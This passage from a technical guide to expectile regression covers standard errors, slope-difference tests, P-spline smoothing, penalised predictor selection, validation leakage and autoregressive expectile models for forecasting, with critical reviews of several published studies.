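The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal. This is called a sandwich formula, and at τ = 0.5 it reduces to the usual heteroscedasticity-robust formula for ordinary regression. For the 0.8-expectile of the five numbers, it gives a variance of 11.45 / 1.6² = 4.47, so the estimate of 6.25 has a standard error of 2.1. The 10 contributes 9 of the 11.45, which shows how much an upper expectile can depend on one point. Five observations are far too few for the normal approximation.

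The formula for the standard errors contains only weights and residuals. The corresponding formula for quantile regression contains the density of the target at the quantile, which is hard to estimate in the tails. Many analysts therefore use the bootstrap instead.

V must be finite, which in practice means the target needs a finite variance at each value of the predictors. Published proofs make stronger assumptions. Lee and colleagues, following Newey and Powell, assume slightly more than four finite moments of the predictors, and Atanane and colleagues assume four for the predictors and the target together. The extra moments also help in practice. A Student t with 3 degrees of freedom has a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, so the sum in the middle of the sandwich converges slowly, and the standard errors are unreliable in moderate samples.

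In their published derivations, Lee and colleagues replace the average weight with 2τ(1−τ). This shortcut is wrong because it assumes that a share τ of the outcomes falls below the τ-expectile, which is true of quantiles but not of expectiles. For 100 uniform observations at τ = 0.1, their formula gives a mean squared error of 0.030, but their own simulations give 0.010. Using the average of the actual weights avoids the error.

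### Testing whether the slopes differ

Estimated slopes at two levels always differ a little by chance. Newey and Powell's test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. For one predictor and two levels, the statistic is

z = (slope at τ₂ − slope at τ₁) / standard error of the difference

If the predictor has no effect on the spread, z is approximately standard normal. With several predictors or more than two levels, the forecaster collects the differences in a vector D, estimates its covariance matrix S, and compares D′S⁻¹D with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per difference.

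The standard error of the difference between coefficients at two levels must account for their covariance, because both fits use the same data. This covariance has the same sandwich form, with wᵢ(τ₁) rᵢ(τ₁) wᵢ(τ₂) rᵢ(τ₂) in the middle and one outer matrix from each level. For normal errors with constant spread, the estimates at 0.1 and 0.9 have a correlation of about 0.49. Treating them as independent would make the standard error of the difference 40% too large, so the test would miss real effects.

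The test needs a fair amount of data. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 10 and the standard deviation of the target rises from 1 to 1.5 over that range. With 400 observations, the expected z for levels 0.1 and 0.9 is about 3.2, usually enough to detect the effect. With 100 observations it is about 1.6, and the test will miss the effect more than half the time.

The classical test fails when there are more predictors than observations, because the fits then need a penalty, which shrinks the coefficients and distorts their distribution. Zhou and Zou adapt the test by fitting penalised expectile regressions at two levels with approximate message passing. This iterative algorithm also produces estimates, before shrinkage, that behave like the true coefficients plus normal noise. They estimate the noise's variance and its covariance between levels from the residuals, then compute a z statistic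 for each predictor.

They simulated 250 observations with 500 predictors, five of which affected the spread, and repeated this 400 times per setting. At a nominal 5% level, the test flagged between 4% and 7% of the irrelevant predictors. Its power depended on the pair of levels and on how many predictors affected the mean:

| Error distribution | Levels 0.2 and 0.8, 5 predictors affect the mean | Levels 0.6 and 0.8, 5 predictors affect the mean | Levels 0.2 and 0.8, 40 predictors affect the mean |
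|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 32% | 17% | 9% |
| Lognormal | 34% | 17% | 9% |

The test has more power with the wider pair of levels because the difference in slopes is d times the gap between the two expectiles of ε. For a standard normal ε, the gap is 1.10 between levels 0.2 and 0.8, but only 0.39 between 0.6 and 0.8. Zhou and Zou advise against very extreme levels, where the estimates are noisier. With 40 predictors in the mean, the power is barely above the false positive rate, so failing to detect heteroscedasticity is weak evidence that there is none.

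They also applied the test to 464 days of supermarket records, using the sales of 928 products, preselected from 6,398, to predict the number of customers. The test flagged 61 products at levels 0.2 and 0.8, and 43 at levels 0.6 and 0.8; 34 products were in both sets. At an unadjusted 5% level, 928 tests would flag about 46 products by chance, so anyone repeating this analysis should correct for the number of tests.

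### Precision compared with quantile regression

For a fair comparison, both methods must estimate the same point, so Atanane and colleagues match each quantile with the expectile level that gives the same value. The table uses their results to show each method's precision relative to quantile regression. A value of 1.5 means that quantile regression needs 1.5 times as many observations for the same accuracy. The columns marked "power 1.5" are for a loss that raises the error to the power 1.5. Efron proposed this compromise, and *The kth power expectile regression* develops it for general powers.

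| Quantile level of the point | Expectile, normal errors | Power 1.5, normal errors | Expectile, Student t (3 df) | Power 1.5, Student t (3 df) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.57 | 1.45 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.92 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.32 | 0.79 |

Under normal errors, expectile regression is much more precise than quantile regression near the centre, but the advantage disappears by the 0.97-quantile. Under the Student t it is less precise everywhere, and in the far tail it needs about three times as much data to match quantile regression. The same precision ratios apply to the slopes when the errors do not depend on the predictors. Many real targets lie between these two cases, so a forecaster should check the tails of the residuals before relying on a gain in precision.

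The power 1.5 loses little precision under normal errors and performs close to quantile regression under the Student t, except in the far tail. However, the fitted value is neither a quantile nor an expectile, so it has neither a quantile's probability interpretation nor an expectile's balance of distances.

### The 2025 hybrid

Atanane and colleagues propose a different compromise, which mixes the two losses:

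(1−γ) × pinball loss + γ × asymmetric squared loss

The method is quantile regression when γ = 0 and expectile regression when γ = 1. The value of γ is chosen by splitting the data, fitting the model on one part for each γ from 0.1 to 0.9, and keeping the γ for which the average gradient of the loss on the other part is closest to zero. The method was tested on normal, Student t and chi-squared errors.

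At the 0.97-quantile of a normal distribution, the hybrid with γ = 0.9 reportedly has about half the variance of quantile regression. For the Student t with 3 degrees of freedom and γ = 0.6, it reportedly has about a quarter of the variance. These figures are hard to believe, because the standard sandwich calculation for the hybrid loss gives a variance only about 5% below that of quantile regression in the normal case and more than twice as high in the Student t case. The paper's variance formula subtracts the two parts of the loss's derivative where it should add them, which may explain some of the gap. The reported efficiency also jumps where it should change smoothly. At the 0.55-quantile of the normal, it is 0.636 for γ = 0 but 0.534 for γ = 0.1, although adding a little squared loss should help there.

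The real-data example has a similar problem. It models a height-for-age score for 4,000 Indian children using five predictors. Planes for higher levels should have more children below them, but the reported shares are 99.5% at level 0.1, 35.6% at level 0.2 and 50.5% at level 0.8. The numerical optimiser probably failed at some levels.

The hybrid also depends on the units of the target, as Atanane and colleagues acknowledge. Changing from metres to centimetres multiplies the absolute errors by 100 and the squared errors by 10,000, so the same γ gives a different fit. The hybrid may still be useful, but there is not enough evidence so far to justify choosing it over quantile regression, expectile regression or the power 1.5.

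### What goes wrong, and what to do

An outlier affects the curves on its own side most. Adding a single outlier ten standard deviations above the fitted value to 100 normal observations raises the 0.9-expectile by about 0.34 standard deviations, the mean by 0.10 and the 0.1-expectile by 0.04. In a regression, an outlier at an extreme value of x also tilts the line, which can create a difference in slopes that looks like heteroscedasticity. To find such points, the forecaster can drop the observations with the largest weighted residuals one at a time, refit the model, and check whether any slope moves by more than its standard error. Errors in the data should be corrected, but genuine extremes should stay because they contain information about the tail. If one of them determines the forecast, quantile regression is the safer choice.

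Typical signs of heavy tails are that a few residuals account for most of the middle matrix in the sandwich estimator, that two halves of the data give very different slopes for the upper expectiles, or that the standard errors do not shrink as data accumulate. If the variance is infinite, the standard errors are meaningless, and quantile regression is again the better tool.

Estimates at extreme levels depend on few observations, even when the tails are light. In a normal sample of 100, the roughly four observations above the 0.99-expectile supply 82% of the total weight, and the fit is about as stable as an equally weighted average of six observations. Patel and colleagues show that the mean squared error of a sample expectile is at most the target's mean squared distance from the true expectile, divided by n and multiplied by the squared ratio of the larger to the smaller of τ and 1−τ.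 This squared ratio is 81 at τ = 0.9 and 9,801 at τ = 0.99. The actual error is far below the bound for normal data, but close to it when rare, large outcomes account for most of the squared distance.

Small samples also pull extreme expectiles towards the centre, because they seldom contain the largest possible outcomes. In Lee and colleagues' simulations with one predictor, uniform errors and a true slope of zero, 100 observations gave an average slope of 0.011 at level 0.1 and −0.010 at level 0.9. This bias is only about one seventh of the typical error, so noise is the bigger problem at these levels. With 300 observations, the bias fell to 0.004 and −0.003. If only a few observations per coefficient lie beyond a fitted line, the forecaster should choose a less extreme level or use fewer predictors.

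A straight line may also not fit the whole range of x. The balance condition holds for the whole sample by construction, but it should also hold approximately within each part of the range. A forecaster can check this by sorting the observations by x into about ten groups and, in each group, comparing τ times the total excess above the line with 1−τ times the total shortfall below it. If the excess side is larger at both ends of the range and smaller in the middle, the true curve bends upwards. Adding x² or another curved term often fixes this. Lines with different slopes also cross somewhere. In the delivery example they cross at x = −2, which is harmless because no distance is negative, but in other data they may cross within the range the forecaster needs.

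Transforming the target can solve several of these problems at once. When the spread grows in proportion to the level, as it often does for sales or prices, taking the logarithm makes the spread roughly constant, shortens the right tail and keeps the forecasts positive. If the data contain zeros, a square root is an alternative. However, the exponential of an expectile of the logarithm is generally not the same expectile of the original variable. For example, if the logarithm of sales is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and median sales are 100, the exponential of the 0.9-expectile of the logarithm is 154, but the 0.9-expectile of sales is 174.

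If the residuals on the log scale have the same distribution at every x, the forecaster can add each residual to the fitted mean of the logarithm at the x of interest, take exponentials, and compute the expectile of the resulting values with the reweighting algorithm. If the distribution changes with x, the forecaster has to convert the log-scale expectiles into quantiles first, because the exponential of a log-scale quantile is the same quantile on the original scale, which is not generally true of expectiles.

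## Smoothing and penalising expectile curves

A forecaster seldom knows in advance how a curve bends or which candidate predictors matter. Adding a penalty term to the loss helps with both problems. A roughness penalty keeps a flexible curve from bending more than the data support. A selection penalty shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors, often to exactly zero.

### Smooth curves from P-splines

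Electricity demand falls as cold days turn mild, then rises again when people switch on air conditioning. A straight line cannot follow this pattern, but a sum of B-splines can. B-splines are a row of overlapping bumps along the predictor, each made of polynomial pieces and each zero outside a short stretch. The curve is

f(x) = a₁B₁(x) + a₂B₂(x) + … + a_K B_K(x)

and the forecaster estimates the heights a₁ to a_K. With few bumps the curve can't bend enough, and with many it follows the noise. Eilers and Marx's P-splines (1996) use plenty of bumps and penalise differences between neighbouring heights. According to *Spatio-temporal expectile regression models* (2019), this is easier to compute than the older smoothing spline, which penalises the integral of a second derivative.

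Schnabel and Eilers (2009), in *Optimal expectile smoothing*, combined P-splines with asymmetric least squares. With the usual second-order differences, the curve for level τ minimises

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ Σ (a_k − 2a_{k−1} + a_{k−2})²

with the same weights wᵢ as in a linear fit. The second sum is zero when the heights lie on a straight line. Heights of 2, 3, 4, 5 cost nothing, while 2, 3, 6, 5 cost 2² + (−4)² = 20, times λ.

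Write B for the matrix with a row for each observation and a column for each bump, W for the diagonal matrix of weights, and D for the matrix that turns heights into second differences. With the weights held fixed, setting the gradient to zero gives BᵀW(y − Ba) = λDᵀDa, so

a = (BᵀWB + λDᵀD)⁻¹ BᵀWy

The refitting step of the reweighting algorithm now uses this formula, and the other steps stay the same. The objective is still convex, so the starting point does not affect the answer.

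At λ = 0 the fit is an unpenalised regression on the bumps. As λ grows, the curve approaches the straight line given by linear expectile regression at that level. The penalty also carries the curve across gaps in the data, because a bump with no observations under it takes its height from its neighbours. Beyond the last observation the heights continue in a straight line. This extrapolation is unreliable far from the data, especially for a tail curve.

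Schnabel and Eilers used the method in *An analysis of life expectancy and economic production using expectile frontier zones* to fit a smooth average of life expectancy against national wealth and smooth upper frontiers that show what the best-performing countries achieve at each level of wealth.

### Two ways to choose λ

Schnabel and Eilers choose λ by asymmetric cross-validation or by the Schall algorithm. Both use the matrix that turns the observations into fitted values,

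H = B(BᵀWB + λDᵀD)⁻¹BᵀW

The diagonal entry hᵢᵢ of the hat matrix measures how strongly observation i influences its own fitted value. The sum of these entries is the effective dimension, a measure of how many parameters the curve uses. As λ grows from 0, the effective dimension falls from K towards 2, the value for a straight line.

Asymmetric cross-validation estimates how well the curve predicts an observation that the fit has not used:

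1. Choose a grid of λ values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
2. For each λ, run the reweighting algorithm until the weights settle.
3. Compute Σ wᵢ rᵢ² / (1−hᵢᵢ)², where rᵢ is the residual.
4. Keep the λ with the smallest sum.

Dividing the ordinary residual by 1−hᵢᵢ gives the residual from leaving observation i out, without refitting the curve n times. The shortcut is exact if removing the observation leaves the other weights unchanged. Otherwise it is an approximation, which is nearly always close enough except at extreme levels in small samples, where removing a single point can move the curve past several others, changing their weights.

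The Schall algorithm needs no grid. It treats the second differences of the heights as random draws with variance δ², and the weighted residuals as noise with variance σ². Under those assumptions the right penalty is λ = σ²/δ², and the algorithm estimates both variances from the fit:

1. Fit the curve with any starting λ, and compute the effective dimension d.
2. Set σ² = Σ wᵢ rᵢ² / (n − d).
3. Set δ² to the sum of squared second differences divided by d − 2.
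4. Set λ = σ²/δ², refit, and repeat until λ stops changing.

The subtraction of 2 allows for the straight line, which the penalty leaves free.

### Whether λ should differ by level

A poor choice of λ affects a tail curve more than the mean curve. If λ is too small, the curve at τ = 0.99 follows individual high observations, crosses neighbouring expectile curves, and lies too low on average. For example, if each stretch of the curve is fitted to only 20 normally distributed observations, their 0.99-expectile averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The true value is 1.72, so new outcomes will exceed the curve too often.

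If λ is too large, the curve misses changes in spread. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the target is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1 + x². The true 0.9-expectile is 0.86 at x = 0 and 1.72 at x = ±1. A very large λ forces a flat line at about 1.17, which 12% of outcomes exceed at x = 0 and 28% exceed at x = ±1, whereas 19% exceed the true expectile at every x. The mean curve in this example is flat, so cross-validation at τ = 0.5 would tend to choose a very large λ. Reusing that value for the tails would hide the change in spread, which is the only effect of x.

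Even when all the curves have the same shape, different levels need different amounts of smoothing. The amount of smoothing depends on λ relative to the average weight of the data, which for normal errors falls from 0.5 at the mean to 0.052 at τ = 0.99. The table shows λ divided by the average weight, scaled so that the mean curve has a value of 1, for normal errors of constant spread in a large sample. The best value of this ratio follows from the sandwich variance, which is 4.8 times as large for the 0.99-expectile as for the mean.

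| Level | Best smoothing | Same λ at every level | Schall algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 1.0 |

A common λ is twice as large as it should be for the 0.99 curve, but this is a mild error because the effective dimension changes only with about the fourth root of λ. The Schall algorithm leaves tail curves too rough because it underestimates their noise. Its noise model treats an observation with a small weight as one with a large variance, but the weights in expectile regression depend only on which side of the curve a point is on. The last column is a best case, because the excess noise inflates δ² and lowers λ further.

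Asymmetric cross-validation avoids this error because an observation above the 0.99 curve has 99 times the hᵢᵢ of one below it at the same x. The advantage disappears if a program replaces each hᵢᵢ with the average, as generalised cross-validation does. Asymmetric cross-validation at each level is safer for levels above about 0.9 or below about 0.1. The chosen λ will vary erratically between levels, and neighbouring curves of very different roughness tend to cross, so it makes sense to smooth log λ across levels before the final fit. Another remedy is to fit a single surface over the predictor and the level together, as Schulze Waltrup and colleagues do.

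### The Bayesian version

The ratio σ²/δ² also appears if one starts from Bayes' rule. Waldmann, Sobotka and Kneib (2018), in *Bayesian Geoadditive Expectile Regression*, give each observation an asymmetric normal density. For a fixed level and scale it is proportional to

exp(−wᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / 2σ²)

and the prior density of the heights is proportional to exp(−aᵀDᵀDa / 2δ²). Multiply the two, take the logarithm, and multiply by −2σ². The result is the P-spline objective with λ = σ²/δ², so the most probable curve, given the two variances, is the penalised expectile curve. Nobody need believe that the data follow the asymmetric normal distribution. It is a working likelihood, chosen because its peak lies in the right place.

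Waldmann and colleagues also place priors on σ² and δ², so the method averages over plausible values of λ instead of fixing one. Because the weights change with the curve, the distribution of the heights has no formula, and the method draws samples from it instead. At each step it proposes new heights from a normal distribution centred on the reweighting update, then accepts or rejects them. The same scheme handles several terms at once. In a model of child growth in Tanzania, Waldmann and colleagues used splines for the mother's body mass index and the child's age, and a penalty matrix linking neighbouring regions for the effect of location.

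One simulation study compared the posterior mean from Bayesian expectile regression with a P-spline fit tuned by asymmetric cross-validation and with boosting, which adds many small fits together. The samples had 100 or 500 observations, and the errors were normal or exponential with changing spread, or Student t with 2 degrees of freedom. The three methods were about equally accurate between levels 0.05 and 0.95. Outside that range, the sampler had numerical trouble with the extreme weights.

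The method's main weakness is its intervals. In a second simulation, with 500 or 1,000 observations, the spread of the target grew towards both ends of the predictor's range. The Bayesian 95% intervals stayed the same width, so they covered the true curve too rarely where the spread was large. Intervals from the sandwich formula correctly widened with the spread. Both kinds performed poorly at a sharp peak in the middle, probably because the penalty flattened the peak.

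The working likelihood also distorts the intervals when the spread is constant. For normal errors, it gives the 0.99-expectile the same variance as the mean, which is about a fifth of the true variance, so a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 63% of the time. At τ = 0.9 the coverage is 89%. A Bayesian fit is a reasonable way to get tail curves, but the forecaster should estimate their uncertainty with a sandwich formula or a bootstrap.

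### Penalties that choose predictors

With many predictors, the usual starting point is a linear model for each level, and the objective becomes

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ′β)² + n P(β)

where P grows with the size of the coefficients and leaves the intercept β₀ free. The common choices are:

- Lasso: λ Σ |βⱼ|.
- Elastic net: λ Σ (m|βⱼ| + ½(1−m)βⱼ²), with m between 0 and 1. At m = 1 it is the lasso, and at m = 0 it is ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but never to exactly zero.
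- Adaptive lasso: λ Σ vⱼ|βⱼ|, where vⱼ is 1 divided by a power of the size of a first estimate of βⱼ, so that strong predictors pay less.
- SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation): a penalty on each coefficient that equals λ|β| up to λ, then (2cλ|β| − β² − λ²) / (2(c−1)) up to cλ, and stays constant at (c+1)λ²/2 beyond that. The constant c is greater than 2, and 3.7 is the usual value.

The effect is easiest to see for one coefficient with the simple loss ½(b − β)², where b is the estimate without a penalty. With λ = 1, the penalised estimates are:

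| b | Lasso | Elastic net, m = 0.5 | Adaptive lasso | SCAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.1 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.8 | 5 |

The lasso takes the same amount off every large coefficient, which biases the coefficients of strong predictors toward zero. The adaptive lasso and SCAD reduce that bias. The elastic net shrinks large coefficients most, but it helps when predictors are strongly correlated. Given temperatures from two nearby weather stations, the lasso tends to pick one almost arbitrarily, while the elastic net spreads the coefficient over both.

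All these penalties depend on the predictors' units, so the forecaster should first divide each predictor by its standard deviation. Each level has its own fit, so the selected predictors can differ between levels. In Boston housing data, *Penalized expectile regression* (Liao, Park and Choi, 2018) found that the coefficient for the property tax rate was close to zero at τ = 0.5 and increased with τ.

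Liao and colleagues also proved that, with a fixed number of predictors and errors with a finite fourth moment, the adaptive lasso and SCAD have the oracle property. In large samples, they drop every irrelevant predictor with probability approaching 1 and estimate the remaining coefficients as precisely as if the relevant predictors were known in advance. For SCAD, the theorem covers only one local minimum of the objective. The SCAD penalty is not convex, so there may be other minima, and a program may stop at one the theorem doesn't cover.

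Their simulations suggest that this matters. They ran two programs on the same objectives, with 100 observations and 50 predictors. At level 0.5 with normal errors, one program's SCAD fits kept a particular relevant predictor in 52% of runs, while the other's never did. For the adaptive lasso, which is convex, both programs kept it in 41% of runs.

### Simulated comparisons with penalised quantile regression

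Liao and colleagues compared the two kinds of regression at levels 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, matching each expectile level to the quantile level with the same value. They used 100 or 200 observations to fit the curves and the same number to choose λ, and repeated each setting 100 times.

In the first design, three predictors affected the mean and one of the three also affected the spread:

Y = 1 + X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + (1 + X₃)ε

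The errors ε were normal or Student t with 10 degrees of freedom, and irrelevant predictors brought the number of predictors to 10 or 50. The second design had normal errors and 20 or 50 predictors, of which four affected the mean and a fifth affected only the spread. The table gives the number of settings in which each method had the smaller total absolute error in the coefficients.

| Design | Penalty | Expectile better | Quantile better | Equal |
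|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Adaptive lasso | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| First | SCAD | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Second | Adaptive lasso | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | SCAD | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Expectile regression did better overall, though many of the differences are no larger than the simulation noise. Quantile regression had a clear advantage in one case, the first design with SCAD and 50 predictors, where it was better in 15 of 20 settings. The largest gap there was an error of 1.28 against 1.61. The error distribution favoured expectiles, since a Student t with 10 degrees of freedom is close to normal. With much heavier tails, quantile regression would probably have done better, as it does without a penalty.

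The second design also tests whether the methods can find a predictor that affects only the spread. Its true coefficient is about −0.6 at level 0.1 and 0.6 at level 0.9. With the adaptive lasso, 100 observations and 50 predictors, quantile regression kept it in 22% of runs at level 0.1 and 20% at level 0.9, and expectile regression kept it in 13% at both. Keeping the predictor is correct at these levels, although Liao and colleagues treat quantile regression's more frequent selection as a possible source of error. At level 0.5, where the true coefficient is zero, quantile regression kept it in 10% of runs and expectile regression in 5%. Neither method found the predictor often, and the result does not support Liao and colleagues' view that expectile regression is better at detecting heteroscedasticity.

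Xu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *An elastic-net penalized expectile regression with applications*, report stronger results for expectiles. Their first design had 8 correlated predictors, 3 of which mattered, with 1,000 observations for fitting and 200 for testing. Another had 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or 15 mattered, and only 60 observations for fitting. The errors were either normal or chi-squared with 2 degrees of freedom, which is strongly right-skewed. They set m = 0.9 and chose λ separately at each level by tenfold cross-validation. In the first design with normal errors, the λ with the lowest cross-validation loss ranged only from 0.041 to 0.047 across levels 0.1 to 0.9.

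The error in the coefficients, measured as the distance between the estimated and true vectors, was:

| Design | Errors | Expectile, levels 0.1 to 0.9 | Quantile, levels 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predictors | Normal | 0.168–0.179 | 0.238–0.267 |
| 8 predictors | Chi-squared | 0.155–0.165 | 0.133–0.148 |
| 100 predictors, 15 relevant | Normal | 0.328–0.379 | 0.331–0.347 |
| 100 predictors, 15 relevant | Chi-squared | 0.451–0.475 | 0.519–0.547 |

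With 8 predictors and skewed errors, quantile regression estimated the coefficients better than expectile regression at every level. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude, largely from prediction measures, that expectile regression is superior for asymmetric errors. Those measures compare every forecast with the true expectile or score it with the asymmetric squared loss. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.9-quantile will do badly on both, because the study does not describe any matching of quantile levels to expectile levels.

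Some of the numbers also look wrong. In the first design, the expectile model selects 3.2 predictors on average at level 0.5, of which 1.1 are reportedly false. That leaves 2.1 true predictors, yet the model reportedly never misses any of the three true ones. With chi-squared errors at the stated scale, least squares using only the three true predictors would have a coefficient error of about 0.34, but the reported figure for penalised least squares is 0.164. The chi-squared errors may have had a smaller scale than stated. The comparison between methods may still hold, but it is weak evidence.

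### Cross-validation for choosing the predictors

Cross-validation can also choose the set of predictors directly. Bousselmi and Ciuperca (2026), in *Model selection by cross-validation in an expectile linear regression*, split the data once at random into a training part and a validation part. They fit an expectile regression for each candidate set of predictors on the training part, with or without an adaptive lasso penalty, and keep the set with the lowest average asymmetric squared loss on the validation part. They prove that the probability of choosing exactly the right set approaches 1, but only if the validation part becomes much larger than the training part, whereas in common practice the training part is larger.

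The reason is a matter of signal and noise. Suppose one candidate set is correct and another adds a single irrelevant predictor. The estimated coefficient of that predictor is pure noise, with a variance proportional to 1/n_t, where n_t is the number of training observations. It raises the validation loss by an average amount also proportional to 1/n_t. The difference in loss between the two sets has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√(n_t n_v), where n_v is the number of validation observations. The ratio of signal to noise therefore grows like √(n_v/n_t). In large samples the chance of rejecting the irrelevant predictor works out as

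1 − (1/π) arctan(2√(n_t/n_v))

at every expectile level. With 20%, 80% and 90% of the data in the validation part, this gives 58%, 75% and 81%. Bousselmi and Ciuperca's simulation with one relevant and one irrelevant predictor, normal errors and 500 observations gave 56%, 75% and 79%. Reaching 95% would take about 160 validation observations for each training observation.

Adding the adaptive lasso helps much more than moving the split. In tests with normal errors and seven predictors, four irrelevant, the lasso rejected all the irrelevant ones in every run at all three splits. Without the penalty, the rate was 60% to 78%. Searching all subsets is also slow. With 30 predictors and no penalty, the search took 8 hours on one data set of 100 observations, and the same search with median regression took almost 16.

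A forecaster usually cares more about accurate predictions than about selecting the right predictors. In the same seven-predictor simulation, the mean squared error of the fitted values rose from 0.0016 with 20% of the data in validation to 0.0107 with 90%, because the smaller training part gave noisier coefficients. Keeping an irrelevant predictor with a small coefficient does less harm to the predictions than this extra noise. If selecting the predictors requires a large validation part, the forecaster should refit the chosen model to all the data afterwards.

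When the errors were very skewed (a shifted fourth power of a normal variable), median regression had a mean squared error of 0.0011 with 20% of the data in validation, against 0.048 for expectile regression and 0.30 for least squares. With normal errors, expectile regression had the lower error, at 0.0016 against 0.0024 for median regression. Expectile regression rejected more irrelevant predictors under both kinds of error.

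### Validating on later data

Random splits and leave-one-out formulas can understate forecast error in time-ordered data, because a held-out observation is easier to predict from its neighbours on both sides than a future one is from the past alone. Suppose that a series has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days, fading geometrically with distance. If one day is left out, the days on either side predict it with an error of about 0.32, whereas the best possible forecast a week ahead has an error of 0.88. When fitting a smooth curve over time, cross-validation that leaves out single days would therefore select a tiny λ, let the curve follow every wiggle, and give an accuracy that no forecast can reach.

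This is leakage, meaning that information reaches the model in validation that it will not have in use. Bousselmi and Ciuperca's second application shows two ways this can happen. The data are 35,040 readings of energy use at a steel plant, which is the number of quarter-hours in a year, and under their method a random split would put readings from the same hour in both the training and validation sets. This probably does little damage with six predictors and no curve over time, but it would do more with a more flexible model. The predictors also include the plant's carbon dioxide emissions, which nobody knows before the energy is used. That is harmless in a study of variable selection, but a forecasting model built the same way would not work in practice.

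Leakage can also occur in data that are not time series. Xu and colleagues tested their method on 53,500 images from CT scans of 74 patients. They split the images at random into training and test sets, so images from the same patient appeared in both. The lower prediction error they report for expectiles is therefore poor evidence that expectiles would predict better for a new patient. The split should have kept each patient's images together.

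For forecasts, the validation should copy the way the model will run:

1. Choose a cutoff date, and fit the curves for each λ using only outcomes known by that date.
2. Forecast the next block of time at the horizon that matters, and compute the asymmetric squared loss at each level.
3. Move the cutoff forward and repeat, then choose the λ with the lowest total loss at each level.
4. Refit with that λ on all the data except a final stretch, and use that stretch once, to measure accuracy.

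Every operation that learns from data, including standardising and screening the predictors, belongs in the first step. If someone picks the 20 predictors most correlated with the target over the whole history, the validation blocks have influenced the model. Predictors must also have the values that were available when the forecast would have been made, such as the weather forecast instead of the observed weather, and the first published figure for economic growth instead of the revised one.

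Tail levels need many blocks because few outcomes in each block lie beyond the curve, so one unusual week can determine which λ looks best. If the best λ differs between blocks, the larger value is usually safer.

Signs of leakage include a selected λ at the smallest value on the grid, a validation loss that hardly rises as the horizon lengthens, and a single predictor that explains almost everything. Another sign is that outcomes exceed the upper curves much more often in use than in validation. A quick check is to repeat the validation with a gap of several weeks between the training data and the validation block. If the loss rises by far more than the longer horizon can explain, leakage probably made the earlier loss too low.

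## Building forecasting models for time series

In a time series, the target's own past is often the best predictor. The forecast e_t for day t is the expectile of y_t given everything known at the end of day t−1, and fitting the model still means minimising the asymmetric squared loss. Forecasters mainly use four kinds of model: autoregressive equations for the expectile, two-step volatility models, kernel curves, and machine-learning models.

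The usual standard errors can remain valid when days are dependent. Kuan and colleagues extend Newey and Powell's theory to stationary series whose dependence fades with time. If the model for e_t is correct, the balance condition for day t implies that the weighted error w_t(y_t − e_t), with w_t equal to τ or 1−τ as before, averages zero whatever happened before that day. The weighted errors are then uncorrelated across days, and the sandwich formula for independent data still holds. If the weighted errors are autocorrelated, the model has missed something in the past, and the standard errors need a correction for the autocorrelation. Forecasts several days ahead need that correction even when the model is right, because the errors of overlapping forecasts include some of the same shocks.

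### Autoregressive expectile models

Turbulent days in financial markets tend to follow turbulent days. In 2004 Engle and Manganelli built this into a quantile model called CAViaR (conditional autoregressive value at risk), and in 2008 Taylor adapted it to expectiles. The simplest version is

e_t = β₀ + β₁ e_{t−1} + β₂ |y_{t−1}|

with separate coefficients for each level τ. For a low level, β₂ is negative, so a large move in either direction pushes the next forecast down. If β₁ is 0.9, half of that push is gone after about a week. Other versions give gains and losses different coefficients, or use squares in place of absolute values.

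The equation follows from a simple model of volatility. Suppose y_t = σ_t η_t, where η_t has the same distribution every day and σ_t = a + bσ_{t−1} + c|y_{t−1}|. The τ-expectile of y_t, e_t, is σ_t times the τ-expectile of η, so multiplying the equation for σ_t by that constant gives the equation for e_t, with β₁ = b at every level τ. Fitting each level separately drops this restriction, so the lower tail can react faster than the upper one, but the fitted curves can cross.

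Because e_{t−1} depends on the coefficients, the model is not a linear regression, and the reweighting algorithm does not apply directly. The forecaster picks a starting value for e_t, such as the sample expectile of the first few hundred days, and then uses a numerical optimiser to search for coefficients that minimise the loss, recomputing the whole path of e_t for each trial set. The loss may have several local minima, so the forecaster should start the optimiser from many points.

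Kuan and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out the lagged expectile. Their models are linear in functions of past returns, so the reweighting algorithm works unchanged. For the 0.05-expectile of daily S&P 500 returns, fitted to 2,522 days from 1995 to 2004, they obtained

e_t = −1.113 + 0.360 y_{t−1} − 0.121 (y_{t−1})₊² + 0.085 (−y_{t−1})₊² − 0.018 (y_{t−2})₊² − 0.126 (−y_{t−2})₊²

The model in squares was chosen over a model in absolute values based on tests of whether each model's weighted errors were correlated with the other's predictors. The evidence was weak, with p-values of 0.17 for the model in squares and 0.08 for the model in absolute values.

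The equation behaves oddly after large falls. The forecasts below assume returns in ordinary percent, which fits the constant, although the paper's summary statistics match base-10 logarithms. The forecast is −1.11% after two flat days and −1.49% after a flat day and then a 2% fall. After a flat day and then a 5% fall it is −0.79%, milder than after two flat days, but it drops to −4.26% if the next day is flat. A quadratic fitted mostly to small returns is unreliable for large ones, and without a lagged expectile the forecasts can jump from day to day. A model that uses absolute values of returns is safer here.

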